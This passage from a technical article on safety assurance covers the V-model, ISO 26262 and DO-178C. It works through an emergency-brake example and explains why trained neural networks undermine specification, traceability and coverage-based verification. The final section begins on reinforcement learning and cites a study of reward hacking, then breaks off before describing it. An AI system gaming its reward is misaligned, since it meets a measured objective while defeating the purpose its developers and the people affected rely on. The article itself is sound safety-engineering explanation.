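# Safety assurance of autonomous systems that learn: reinforcement learning, self-supervised learning and opaque neural networks

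## How do the waterfall and V-model processes show that a system is safe?

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, both before it enters service and while it operates. Aviation, the car industry, railways and nuclear power all practise it under their own standards. It has become harder with the spread of autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and drones, which sense their surroundings and act without a person controlling each action.

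Engineers have long assured software by writing down its requirements, deriving a design and then code from them, and testing the result against them. The waterfall and the V-model are the two best-known descriptions of this process, and the car industry's main safety standard explicitly follows the V-model. Many autonomous systems now depend on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written instructions. How much this matters depends on what the older process delivers and the assumptions it relies on.

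### The waterfall and Royce's warning

The waterfall process goes back to *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970) by Winston Royce, an engineer who had spent years on software for spacecraft missions. The paper lays out seven steps for delivering a large program to a customer: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Royce expected some back-and-forth between neighbouring steps. He also thought the order was useful because the finished requirements give the team a firm baseline to return to when the design runs into trouble.

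Royce warned that a single pass through these steps is "risky and invites failure", because testing comes last and developers can't observe the program's actual timing, storage use and data transfer until then. If the program fails at that stage, fixing it may require changes so large that they violate the requirements on which the design is based. The project then has to start over, and its schedule or cost can overrun by up to 100 percent.

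*The Waterfall Model*, an online account, says that Royce never used that name and that many people who cite his paper have not read it. SEBoK's *Sequential Development Approach*, an article in a reference wiki for systems engineers, presents his diagram as a cautionary example. That goes further than Royce, who called the approach fundamentally sound and proposed five additions to it. First, he wanted a preliminary program design before the analysis, so that engineers would discover limits on memory and timing early. Second, he wanted far more documentation. He thought a 30-page specification was adequate for five million dollars of hardware, but wanted more than a thousand pages for the same amount spent on software. Third, he advised building a new kind of program twice, with a pilot version taking perhaps ten months of a thirty-month project. Fourth, he wanted specialists to plan the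 testing, a second person to look over every piece of code, and a test of every logic path at least once, though he knew that some colleagues thought this nearly impossible. Fifth, he wanted the customer formally involved before delivery. The documents and the path-by-path tests became central to safety-critical software.

### The V-model

In the 1980s engineers in Germany and the United States independently rearranged the waterfall sequence into a V. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)*, which takes its definition from Forsberg and Mooz (1991), places user needs at the upper left and a system that users have validated at the upper right. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking the system into smaller and more exact specifications, and write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, assembling the pieces and checking each level of assembly against the specification at the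 same height.

| Left arm: what engineers write | Right arm: how they check it | Evidence from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| User needs and intended conditions of use | Trials in realistic use | The system serves its purpose |
| System requirements | Tests of the complete system | Measured behaviour for each requirement |
| Architecture: the parts and their interfaces | Integration tests | The parts exchange the right data in time |
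| Design of each unit | Unit tests, reviews and code analysis | Each unit does what its specification states |

Engineers usually plan each test while they write the matching specification. This partly addresses Royce's complaint, because if nobody knows how to test a requirement, the engineers find out years before the test phase.

The right arm of the V contains two kinds of check, verification and validation. Verification shows that a system or component meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that the system and its requirements serve the intended purpose in the real world. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as checking that the system was built correctly, and validation as checking that the right system was built. A product can pass every verification test and still fail validation, because its requirements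 may be wrong.

People often read the V from left to right as a schedule, and advocates of agile development (short cycles of building and revising) therefore criticise it as a form of waterfall. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, treat it as the main example of a sequential process, although their version has a vertical arrow for validation with users throughout development. Busch and Garstecki (2025), in *Generalizing the Systems Engineering Vee*, instead describe it as a logical concept that relates needs, solutions and checks and "does not show time". On their account, a team can go round the V in every two-week sprint, or once for each formal project gate. Their reading is more useful for safety purposes, because an assessor needs a current test result for every current specification at release, and the number of loops it took to get there matters less. The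 V can therefore still apply when a team works iteratively, as almost every machine-learning team does.

### Hazards, integrity levels and traceability

Hazard analysis, at the top left of the V, adds safety requirements to a process that is also used for ordinary software such as payroll programs. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, decide on a measure against it, and turn that measure into a requirement. Safety requirements then go through the V like any others, except that the checks get stricter as the possible harm grows. A grade called the integrity level sets how strict the checks are.

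The safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, adapts a general industrial standard called IEC 61508, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in the car industry. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the team gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest), based on how badly people could get hurt, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could still avert the harm. The safety goal for that hazard takes on its level, and so does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal. The level then determines how strongly the standard recommends each of the 75 techniques listed in its software part. Graceful degradation, meaning that a system with a fault keeps a reduced service going, is "highly recommended" from ASIL C upward. Independent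 parallel redundancy, where separate channels do the same job, is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

For aircraft software the corresponding document is DO-178C, which regulators recognised in 2013. Its levels run the other way, from A, the most critical, down to E, which has no objectives. *Explicate ’78* (2018), a study by Holloway and Graydon for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the level depends on the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012) notes that developers may choose a waterfall or any other life cycle, provided they define the criteria for moving from one process to the next and keep to them.

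Both processes rely on traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and test that correspond to it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a clause of ISO 26262 that requires developers to verify each software unit and show through traceability that it fulfils the safety requirements allocated to it. The verification methods listed there include walk-throughs, inspection, formal (mathematical) verification and analysis of the source code. Developers can trace requirements forwards to find any that nobody implemented, and trace code backwards to find any that meets no requirement and so may do something no one intended.

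### An emergency brake, from hazard to test

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the driver fails to react to an obstacle. Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. Half a second passes before the brakes take hold, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

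d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

In the hazard analysis, the team identifies at least two hazards: the car does not brake for a person, or it brakes hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. For the first hazard, the team sets a safety goal that, at speeds up to 15 m/s on dry roads in daylight, the car shall stop before it reaches a stationary pedestrian in its path. The speed, road and light conditions are part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

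The team derives a detection requirement from the goal. Detecting a pedestrian at less than 26.25 m is too late, so the team adds a margin and writes that the detector shall report a stationary pedestrian in the car's path at a distance of at least 30 m. At 15 m/s, the car covers the extra 3.75 m in a quarter of a second. If the system runs twenty times a second, the detector has five cycles to detect a pedestrian it initially missed.

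The architecture divides the job between a detector, a decision module and a brake controller, and shares out the half second among them: waiting for the next cycle, calculating, and building up brake pressure. The decision module then gets its own specification. Every 50 milliseconds it receives a distance, the car's speed and a yes or no on whether the pedestrian is in the path. It shall command full braking if the pedestrian is in the path and the distance is no greater than 0.5v + v²/12. A programmer can write that almost word for word:

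```
bool must_brake(float distance_m, float speed_mps, bool in_path) {
    float stop_m = 0.5f * speed_mps + speed_mps * speed_mps / 12.0f;
    return in_path && distance_m <= stop_m;
}
```

Three unit tests follow from the specification.

| Distance | Speed | In path? | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.25 m | 15 m/s | yes | brake |
| 26.30 m | 15 m/s | yes | do not brake |
| 20.00 m | 15 m/s | no | do not brake |

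A reviewer who knows the stopping formula can check the second line of the code by eye, because the 12 is twice the braking rate. If the supplier later reports that the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², engineers can follow the trace links to the 12, which must become 10, and to the tests that must change with it.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal logic the tests have exercised, which partly answers whether three tests are enough. As Holloway sets out, DO-178C requires more coverage at higher levels. Level D requires none. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, which the first test in the table does alone. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the second test becomes necessary. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition inside a decision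 can independently change the outcome. Only the third test shows this for "in path".

MC/DC began as a compromise because the committee behind the aviation standard wanted tests to explore the logic of Level A software fully, but trying every combination of conditions was impractical. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can achieve MC/DC. NASA requires complete MC/DC for its own safety-critical software and lists ISO 26262 at ASIL D among the standards with a similar requirement.

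Holloway stresses that structural coverage is a check on the tests, not a form of testing. Engineers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests did not reach. Unreached code means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Full coverage therefore leaves much unproved. For example, all three tests above would still pass if the braking rate of 6 m/s² were wrong for the real car.

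The team next moves up the right arm of the V and joins the parts. In an integration test, they send detector messages to the module and check whether the brakes reach full pressure within the half-second budget. In the system test, someone drives the car at 15 m/s toward a dummy on a track to see whether it stops.

Validation checks whether the requirements are right for the roads where people will drive. If autumn rain cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m to stop. It starts its half-second response 26.25 m from the pedestrian, as specified, and hits them at about 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h. Every verification result remains correct, because the fault is in the requirements. The developers can fix it by keeping the function off wet roads or by requiring a longer detection range and an earlier braking point.

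### The safety case

By this stage the project has a hazard log, specifications, trace links, test reports and coverage figures. Someone still has to explain why these show that the car is acceptably safe. The explanation is called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which Holloway and Graydon divide into conclusions, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. For the emergency brake, the conclusion is that the car stops for stationary pedestrians. The evidence includes the track results, the context is daylight and speeds up to 15 m/s, and one assumption is a braking rate of 6 m/s². Because the assumption is written down, a critic can challenge it, and someone is likely to ask in a meeting whether it holds in rain.

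ISO 26262 requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case, while DO-178C sets objectives for each level and mostly omits the reasons behind them, so its argument stays implicit. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed that argument level by level and found that it depends on a separate safety process and the system requirements that process produces, both of which fall outside DO-178C. Holloway had earlier explained that if the requirements include everything needed for adequate safety, then software that meets them is adequately safe, and the software team only has to demonstrate correctness. The inference is valid, but it establishes safety only if the requirements really are complete in this sense.

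In 2012, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The software did largely what its designers had specified, so the crashes are evidence about requirements more than about coding. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that people know little about whether the standards produced it. Airlines also have trained pilots, strict maintenance and a habit of investigating every accident, and no one has run the industry without the standards for comparison.

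### What the process takes for granted

The braking example went smoothly because several unstated assumptions held. One was that the team knew what it wanted and could write it down completely. Salay and colleagues find the same assumption in the left arm of the V in ISO 26262, where engineers can verify each refinement only if the level above fully specifies the behaviour. DO-178C likewise calls for a comprehensive set of requirements before the software work begins.

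People could also read the design. Royce's check by a second person, the inspections in ISO 26262 and the reviewer who recognised the 12 all rely on code whose parts a person can understand. Test coverage does too, because finding an untested line is informative only when someone can say what the line is for.

The team checked the decision module without the detector or the brakes, and assumed the result would still hold after assembly. This works when the parts are separate and their interfaces are precisely defined. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 limits the size of components partly because assessors understand a complex system by understanding its parts.

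Finally, the cars on sale run the same software that was tested on the track. Configuration management, the practice of recording and freezing exact versions, ensures this. The evidence applies only to a particular version, and Fairley and colleagues add that a modification during production may require engineers to verify and validate the system again.

Learned components challenge all four assumptions. In the example, the decision module implements the stopping formula in two lines of code. The detector's one requirement is to report a pedestrian at 30 m, but no programmer can translate that into rules about pixels, so developers use neural networks for such tasks.

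### Neural networks and three ways of training them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned in training. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. A pedestrian detector, for example, takes the pixels of a camera image as input and outputs positions and probabilities. Training repeatedly compares the output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and people can seldom say what a single weight means.

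Supervised learning trains a network on examples paired with correct answers, usually supplied by people. For object recognition, as the National Academies describe, a person draws a box around every object in an image and labels it, for example as "car" or "bicycle". The network learns to reproduce the boxes and labels, including any recurring mistakes.

Self-supervised learning trains a network to predict one part of unlabelled data from another, such as a hidden patch of an image from the rest of the image, or the next moment of a driving video from the moments before. The network has to learn regularities of streets and traffic to predict well. Developers then use what it has learned to build a specific function, such as pedestrian detection, often with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

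Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The system observes a situation, acts, receives a reward or penalty and adjusts, typically over a very large number of attempts in a simulator. The result is a policy, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. For the emergency brake, a developer might reward smooth progress and penalise collisions. The policy would then learn when to brake without anyone having written down the figure of 26.25 m.

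## What changes when an opaque neural network replaces written code?

Suppose the team building the emergency brake trains a neural network as the detector, using supervised learning on labelled camera images, and keeps the decision module and the brake controller as written code. Twenty times a second, the network turns an image into a set of boxes, each with a position and a probability that it contains a pedestrian. A few lines of ordinary code then convert any box above a chosen probability into the yes or no and the distance that the decision module expects.

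Much of the V stays the same, including the hazards, the safety goal and the requirement to report a stationary pedestrian at 30 m. At the top of the right arm, someone still drives the car toward a dummy. The difficulty is lower in the V, where the team has to turn the 30 m requirement into something that people can specify, read and test in isolation.

| Step in the V | Decision module (written code) | Detector (trained network) |
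|---|---|---|
| Unit specification | A formula that covers every possible input | A large collection of labelled images |
| Implementation | Two lines by a programmer | Millions of weights from a training run |
| Review | A second person recognises the 12 | Nobody can judge a weight by reading it |
| Trace link | From the braking rate to the 12 and its tests | From the requirement to the images, then to all the weights at once |
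| Structural coverage | Three tests, each of which adds something | One image reaches 100% |
| Unit test result | Pass or fail | An error rate |

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that the V-model has to change to accommodate such components. The difficulties begin with the specification.

### Training data as requirements

Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, specialists in the safety of self-driving cars, described the problem in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). The V model needs requirements on its left arm, but nobody specifies what a pedestrian looks like. The network's behaviour comes from the training set, which therefore acts as the requirements. Checking whether the requirements are complete means checking whether the training images are complete.

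One of their examples is a person in a wheelchair. If the team collected its images on streets where few wheelchair users passed, the detector may fail to report them, and the data set will contain no sign of the omission. A reviewer would find it much harder to notice that wheelchairs are missing from a million photographs than from a written specification.

The team could respond by writing requirements for the data set, for example that it shall contain 5,000 images of wheelchair users in daylight at distances of 10 to 40 m. Koopman and Wagner object that this only moves the problem from specifying the system to specifying the data. Someone still has to list every kind of person and situation that matters, and the team chose machine learning because nobody could write such a list. A list that includes wheelchair users may leave out people on crutches or someone kneeling to tie a shoe.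 The team would also have to justify the figure of 5,000.

Salay and Czarnecki, in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show that "pedestrian" can be only partly defined in writing. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. That condition is sufficient, but it misses wheelchair users and anyone whose head is behind a sign. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition, which rules out lamp posts but not dogs or dustbins. Anything that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one remains undefined. A program that checks the sufficient condition also needs definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which are as hard to write as the definition of "pedestrian". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer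 Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, calls this a "semantic gap", meaning that people intend more for the system than they manage to specify.

A training set, however large, is also a weaker statement than a specification. The rule that the car shall brake when the distance is no greater than 0.5v + v²/12 covers infinitely many cases, including speeds that nobody tested, while a labelled image covers only one. For inputs outside the training set, the National Academies explain, safety depends on a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way. Salay and Czarnecki argue that training does not count as verification, because it only fits the model to the examples as closely as the method allows.

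The National Academies accept that data serve as the specification and propose to engineer the data accordingly. They state in Finding 3-4 that developers need to specify a learned component by the amount of training data and the dimensions along which the data must vary. Designers would first divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. For each scenario, they would collect a first batch of data, train on it, plot accuracy against the number of examples, and extrapolate the curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy. Separate teams would write requirements independently, and close agreement between them would count as evidence that the requirements are valid.

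Koopman and Wagner's objection still applies, since someone has to think of the wheelchair, and two teams can overlook the same case. But the team is better off, because a wheelchair organisation or a regulator can read a catalogue of a few hundred scenarios and point out what is missing, which outsiders can't do with a million photographs.

Sometimes a team can avoid the problem. Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to check first whether the safety requirement needs machine learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and engineers can program it using radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). An emergency brake that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. However, it brakes more often for things such as a drifting cardboard box, and the team's other hazard was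 hard braking for no good reason with a lorry close behind. The stricter requirement is easier to assure, but it shifts some of the risk from pedestrians to the people in the lorry and the back seat of the car.

### Traceability ends at the weights

Aviation's development processes require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code, according to AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by a research consortium that includes Airbus, Boeing and the US aviation regulator. In the detector, the forward trace from the 30 m requirement reaches the training images and then the training run, which adjusts all the weights together. No group of weights corresponds to the 30 m requirement, and a single weight may affect the output for pedestrians, lorries and empty roads. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that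 engineers can make only limited direct links between requirements and implementation because people cannot interpret the weights.

The backward trace, which helps teams find unwanted functions in written code, also fails, and this may be the greater loss. An engineer cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. If the detector has learned an unwanted behavior, such as treating every upright dark shape beside a bus stop as a person, inspecting the weights will not reveal it.

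Repairs also become less predictable. When the brake supplier reported a lower braking rate, developers could follow the trace links to a 12 and change it to a 10. If a test driver now reports that the detector misses people with open umbrellas, the developers have no number to correct. They add umbrella images and train again, and the new run may shift every weight. Salay and colleagues call this instability. Training can settle on different solutions even from the same data, and two solutions may behave alike but differ greatly inside. That makes it hard to debug a model or reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment, and it also affects whether an approval remains valid after retraining.

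Developers can still record which images, labels, settings and training run produced each version of the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Europe's aviation regulator expects this kind of documentation, from raw data to the final model. It helps engineers find the cause of an anomaly and confirm that the approved version is the one on board. These records show where the network came from, but a traditional trace link also helped show that the code did what the requirement said.

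More is lost in an end-to-end design, where a single network also replaces the decision module, taking in camera images and putting out brake commands. The interface where the team could check the stopping formula disappears, and so does the 26.25 m figure. Salay and colleagues concluded that in an end-to-end system the separate software unit "no longer exists", and advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage such designs. Even if researchers find what look like functional parts inside the trained network, a slightly different training set can rearrange them.

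### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

Stripped of detail, the program that runs the detector is a loop over the network's layers:

```
for (int k = 0; k < LAYERS; k++)
    x = clip(multiply(W[k], x) + b[k]);  // clip: negative numbers become 0
```

The program executes every statement for every image. The loop condition is true for each layer and false at the end. Inside `clip`, the program checks whether a number is negative, and among thousands of units a single image will almost certainly give both results. One photograph of an empty road therefore satisfies statement coverage, decision coverage and even MC/DC, the strictest measure that aviation uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input also exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% neuron coverage.

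Coverage was useful because engineers could investigate the lines their tests hadn't reached. When a single test achieves full coverage, they have no unreached lines to investigate. ISO 26262 tells developers to add tests or give a rationale when structural coverage is insufficient, but the detector would never trigger that requirement.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. For most of the networks they examined, one randomly picked input ran all the code but covered less than 10% of the neurons, so further tests could still raise neuron coverage. They reasoned that untested combinations of neurons could produce undetected errors. For example, a network that tells faces from cars may have neurons that respond to "nose" and to "red",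 but ordinary test images will rarely contain a red nose.

One testing tool takes several networks trained for the same job and adjusts an input step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so people don't have to label each new test by hand. Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors, on average one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a stretch of road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

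These results show that the search finds errors, but not that neuron coverage is the reason. Pei and colleagues noted that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. Yan and colleagues later found that coverage-driven tests were worse than a simpler, gradient-based method at both uncovering defects and making networks more robust. The simpler method calculates which small change to an input would most increase the network's error and makes that change. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) replicated the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and also found the coverage-driven method less effective. However, they found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. The two methods therefore seem to find partly different weaknesses, so a developer could have reason to use both.

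*D-Score* (2023) summarises less favourable evaluations, in which test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and skewed the network's predictions. A team that tried to maximise neuron coverage could therefore make its test set worse.

Researchers have refined neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage and evaluates finer versions, including one that divides each neuron's output range into sections and another modelled on MC/DC. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that Neural Coverage is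 not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it.

Their example uses a single neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two. Yuan and colleagues had suggested counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

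*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies several of the measures to language models, which are far larger than the networks of 2017. At that size, the amount of computation becomes an obstacle. For one MC/DC-style criterion, it grows with the square of the number of neurons and roughly with the square of the number of tests, so a million neurons and a thousand tests would take something like 10¹⁸ steps.

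The deeper weakness of neuron coverage is that a neuron below its threshold does not correspond to anything in the requirements, unlike an untested branch in the decision module. Neuron coverage may help to generate tests, but it is poor evidence that the tests are sufficient until someone can say what each neuron is for.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

Two studies by the same research group assessed what these failures meant for ISO 26262, the car industry's standard. Both examined the first edition, from 2011, and assumed that machine learning would be confined to individual components. Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard's 34 software techniques for single units. About 40% did not apply to a learned component because they concern source code. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no meaning for a table of weights. Others needed adapting,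 such as the walk-through, in which people follow a program's logic together. Techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values, applied unchanged. So did fault injection, because engineers can break connections or alter weights at random and observe the effect. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower integrity levels, where the possible harm is smaller.

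The following year, Salay and Czarnecki assessed the standard's whole software part, in which they counted 83 methods. They also calculated the weighted share of methods that still work when a specification or a readable implementation is missing. For each integrity level, they weighted a method 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then divided the weight of the methods that still work by the total. They scored testing separately from other verification, such as inspection, analysis and proof, and averaged the scores over the four levels.

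| Situation | Verification other than testing | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but a method must be usable under both conditions, so their figures imply that at most 26% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply. The scores reflect the researchers' own judgement, and they count techniques without measuring how much safety each one provides. Still, they help to explain why debate about learned components so often turns to testing, because most other kinds of verification cannot be used when nobody can read the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki wanted to keep the standard's logic and fill the gaps with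 partial specifications, requirements for data sets, and protective designs around the network.

Swedish carmakers had run into similar difficulties in practice. *Safely Entering the Deep* describes six workshops that Markus Borg and colleagues held with experts from companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The participants did not know whether ISO 26262 would class a network as a software unit or as a larger component. They asked what complete test coverage could mean for a network, which accuracy measure belonged in its requirements, and whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure. In a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries, 29 said their organisations considered machine-learning features particularly hard to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Borg and colleagues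 expected that new standards would be needed, since they doubted that small updates to ISO 26262 would be enough.

Several newer standards address the complaints in these older studies, but the underlying difficulty remained in 2025. The National Academies wrote in Finding 3-1 that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the surroundings incompletely and partly because the components are inherently statistical. Finding 3-8 adds that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The earlier studies mainly examined which clauses of a standard still made sense, but rewording clauses will not fix the performance problems that the National Academies describe.

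### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Developers usually measure a network's accuracy on images that they held back from training. This accuracy is informative only if those images resemble the real world in relevant ways. A spurious correlation can make the test misleading, because it is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but has no real connection with it. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears.

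The same thing could happen to the pedestrian detector. If most people in the training images are standing on zebra crossings, the network may use the stripes as evidence of a person. The held-back images show the same streets with the same stripes, so the accuracy figure looks excellent. The fault shows up only when someone steps out between parked cars. Adding more test images from the same source would not reveal it.

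The National Academies therefore call for tests for spurious correlations (Finding 3-6). Testers can replace the background of an image, or change another detail that should be irrelevant, and check whether the output changes. They can also use explanation tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision, though how far these tools can be trusted is a separate question. Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring developers to analyse why each test passed or failed and to give a causal justification for every feature a model uses. Average image brightness, for example, would be unacceptable as a feature in a pedestrian detector even if it predicted pedestrians well. Ordinary unit testing has no equivalent step, because a reviewer can see in the code how the decision module arrives at "brake".

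### Distribution shift

A network can also fail because conditions in use differ from those in its training data. This is called distribution shift, and the National Academies distinguish three causes.

The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain. The brake's domain is daylight on dry roads, which includes a low winter sun shining straight into the camera. If the team collected its images in summer, the detector was trained on no examples of this, even though the car is being used as intended. Participants in the Swedish workshops similarly questioned whether images from a car's camera would serve for a truck, whose camera is mounted much higher.

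Simulation is another source of mismatch. Developers can't place real children in front of moving cars, so they generate such scenes by computer. The detector may then depend on details of the artificial images that real images lack.

The least obvious cause is a change in how often each situation occurs. Training usually reduces the average error, and the cheapest way to do that is to perform well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people on foot and 5% of wheelchair users, and that wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians in the test data. The overall miss rate is then

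0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 5% ≈ 0.12%

On the street outside a rehabilitation clinic, where perhaps one pedestrian in five uses a wheelchair, it becomes

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

The miss rate is almost nine times higher, although nobody has changed a weight and every image falls within the domain. The National Academies describe the same effect in medical imaging, where a system trained at a university hospital performs worse at a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or people from rural areas.

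The example also shows why a single accuracy figure makes a poor safety requirement. The 0.12% is correct, but it doesn't show that the car misses one group of people one time in twenty. Finding 3-8 therefore requires verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. In practice the team would set a separate limit for each scenario in its catalogue, with stricter limits where a miss does more harm. These limits protect only the groups that someone thought to include in the catalogue.

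### Opacity, randomness and statistical error

Engineers who want to treat a network as ordinary software can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the network performs fixed arithmetic once training ends and the developers freeze the weights. The same image then produces the same boxes every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" and agree statistically with the training data. In the survey by Borg and colleagues, however, three of the sixteen people who commented on the main challenges named the "intrinsic non-determinism" of machine learning.

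The reply is right about a frozen model, which normally contains no randomness. Randomness enters during training, for instance through random starting weights, and from the world, as when rain falls on the lens. Developers can give the finished model a version number, store it and install identical copies in every car, so the product on sale can still be the one that passed the tests. AVSI expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service. Even with a frozen model, Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, moving the network from the powerful computers used for training to the limited hardware on board can introduce subtle differences unless engineers control the transfer.

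Repeatability, however, provides only limited assurance. The steering network that turned into the guardrail was repeatable, since it would turn left for the original image and right for the darker one on every run. A tester who has seen the result for the original image knows exactly what the network will do with that image, but little about what it will do at dusk. The stopping formula, in contrast, lets a tester work out the result for every distance and speed.

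Opacity is a separate property. A model is opaque if people can't work out from its weights why it produced an output or what it will output next. Some learned models are not opaque. Salay and colleagues give the example of a weather model that a person can inspect because its parts represent things like temperature and type of precipitation. It will still get some forecasts wrong. A better explanation of the pedestrian detector would help engineers find its mistakes, but it wouldn't remove any of them.

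Statistical error is the share of inputs for which the output is wrong. In a frozen network those errors are systematic, which matters for the emergency brake. The detector gets its first image at 30 m and five more before the car reaches 26.25 m. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. If the misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. But the six images show the same person in the same clothes, a quarter of a second apart. If the network misses a wheelchair user in the first image, it will probably miss them in the others too, so the true chance of hitting someone may be much closer to one in a hundred.

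Treating a network's errors as hardware failures, the possibility the Swedish engineers raised, would make the paperwork manageable, but the statistics would be wrong. ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failure. Salay and Czarnecki explain that it treats every failed software test as serious, since programmers can eliminate errors on known inputs. A detector that is right on 99.9% of 100,000 test images therefore leaves a hundred failures for someone to assess. A spare processor gives real protection because it wears out at a different time from the first, but a second copy of the same network fails on the same images. A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, which is why Salay and colleagues suggested building redundant detectors from different kinds of model and different training sets.

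## What does reinforcement learning make harder to assure?

The pedestrian detector is opaque, but testers can check its answers because a person can look at an image and say whether it contains a pedestrian. Suppose the team now also replaces the written decision module with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so that a reward takes the place of the written braking rule. The policy receives the distance, the speed and the detector's yes or no, and chooses how hard to brake twenty times a second.

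### The training loop and its objective

A training episode begins when the simulator supplies a state, such as a car travelling at 15 m/s with a pedestrian 40 m ahead. The policy picks an action, the simulator calculates the next state, and a small program calculates the reward. These steps repeat until the episode ends, when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The next batch uses the updated policy.

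The algorithm tries to maximise the expected discounted reward. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, uses the standard form, which written out is

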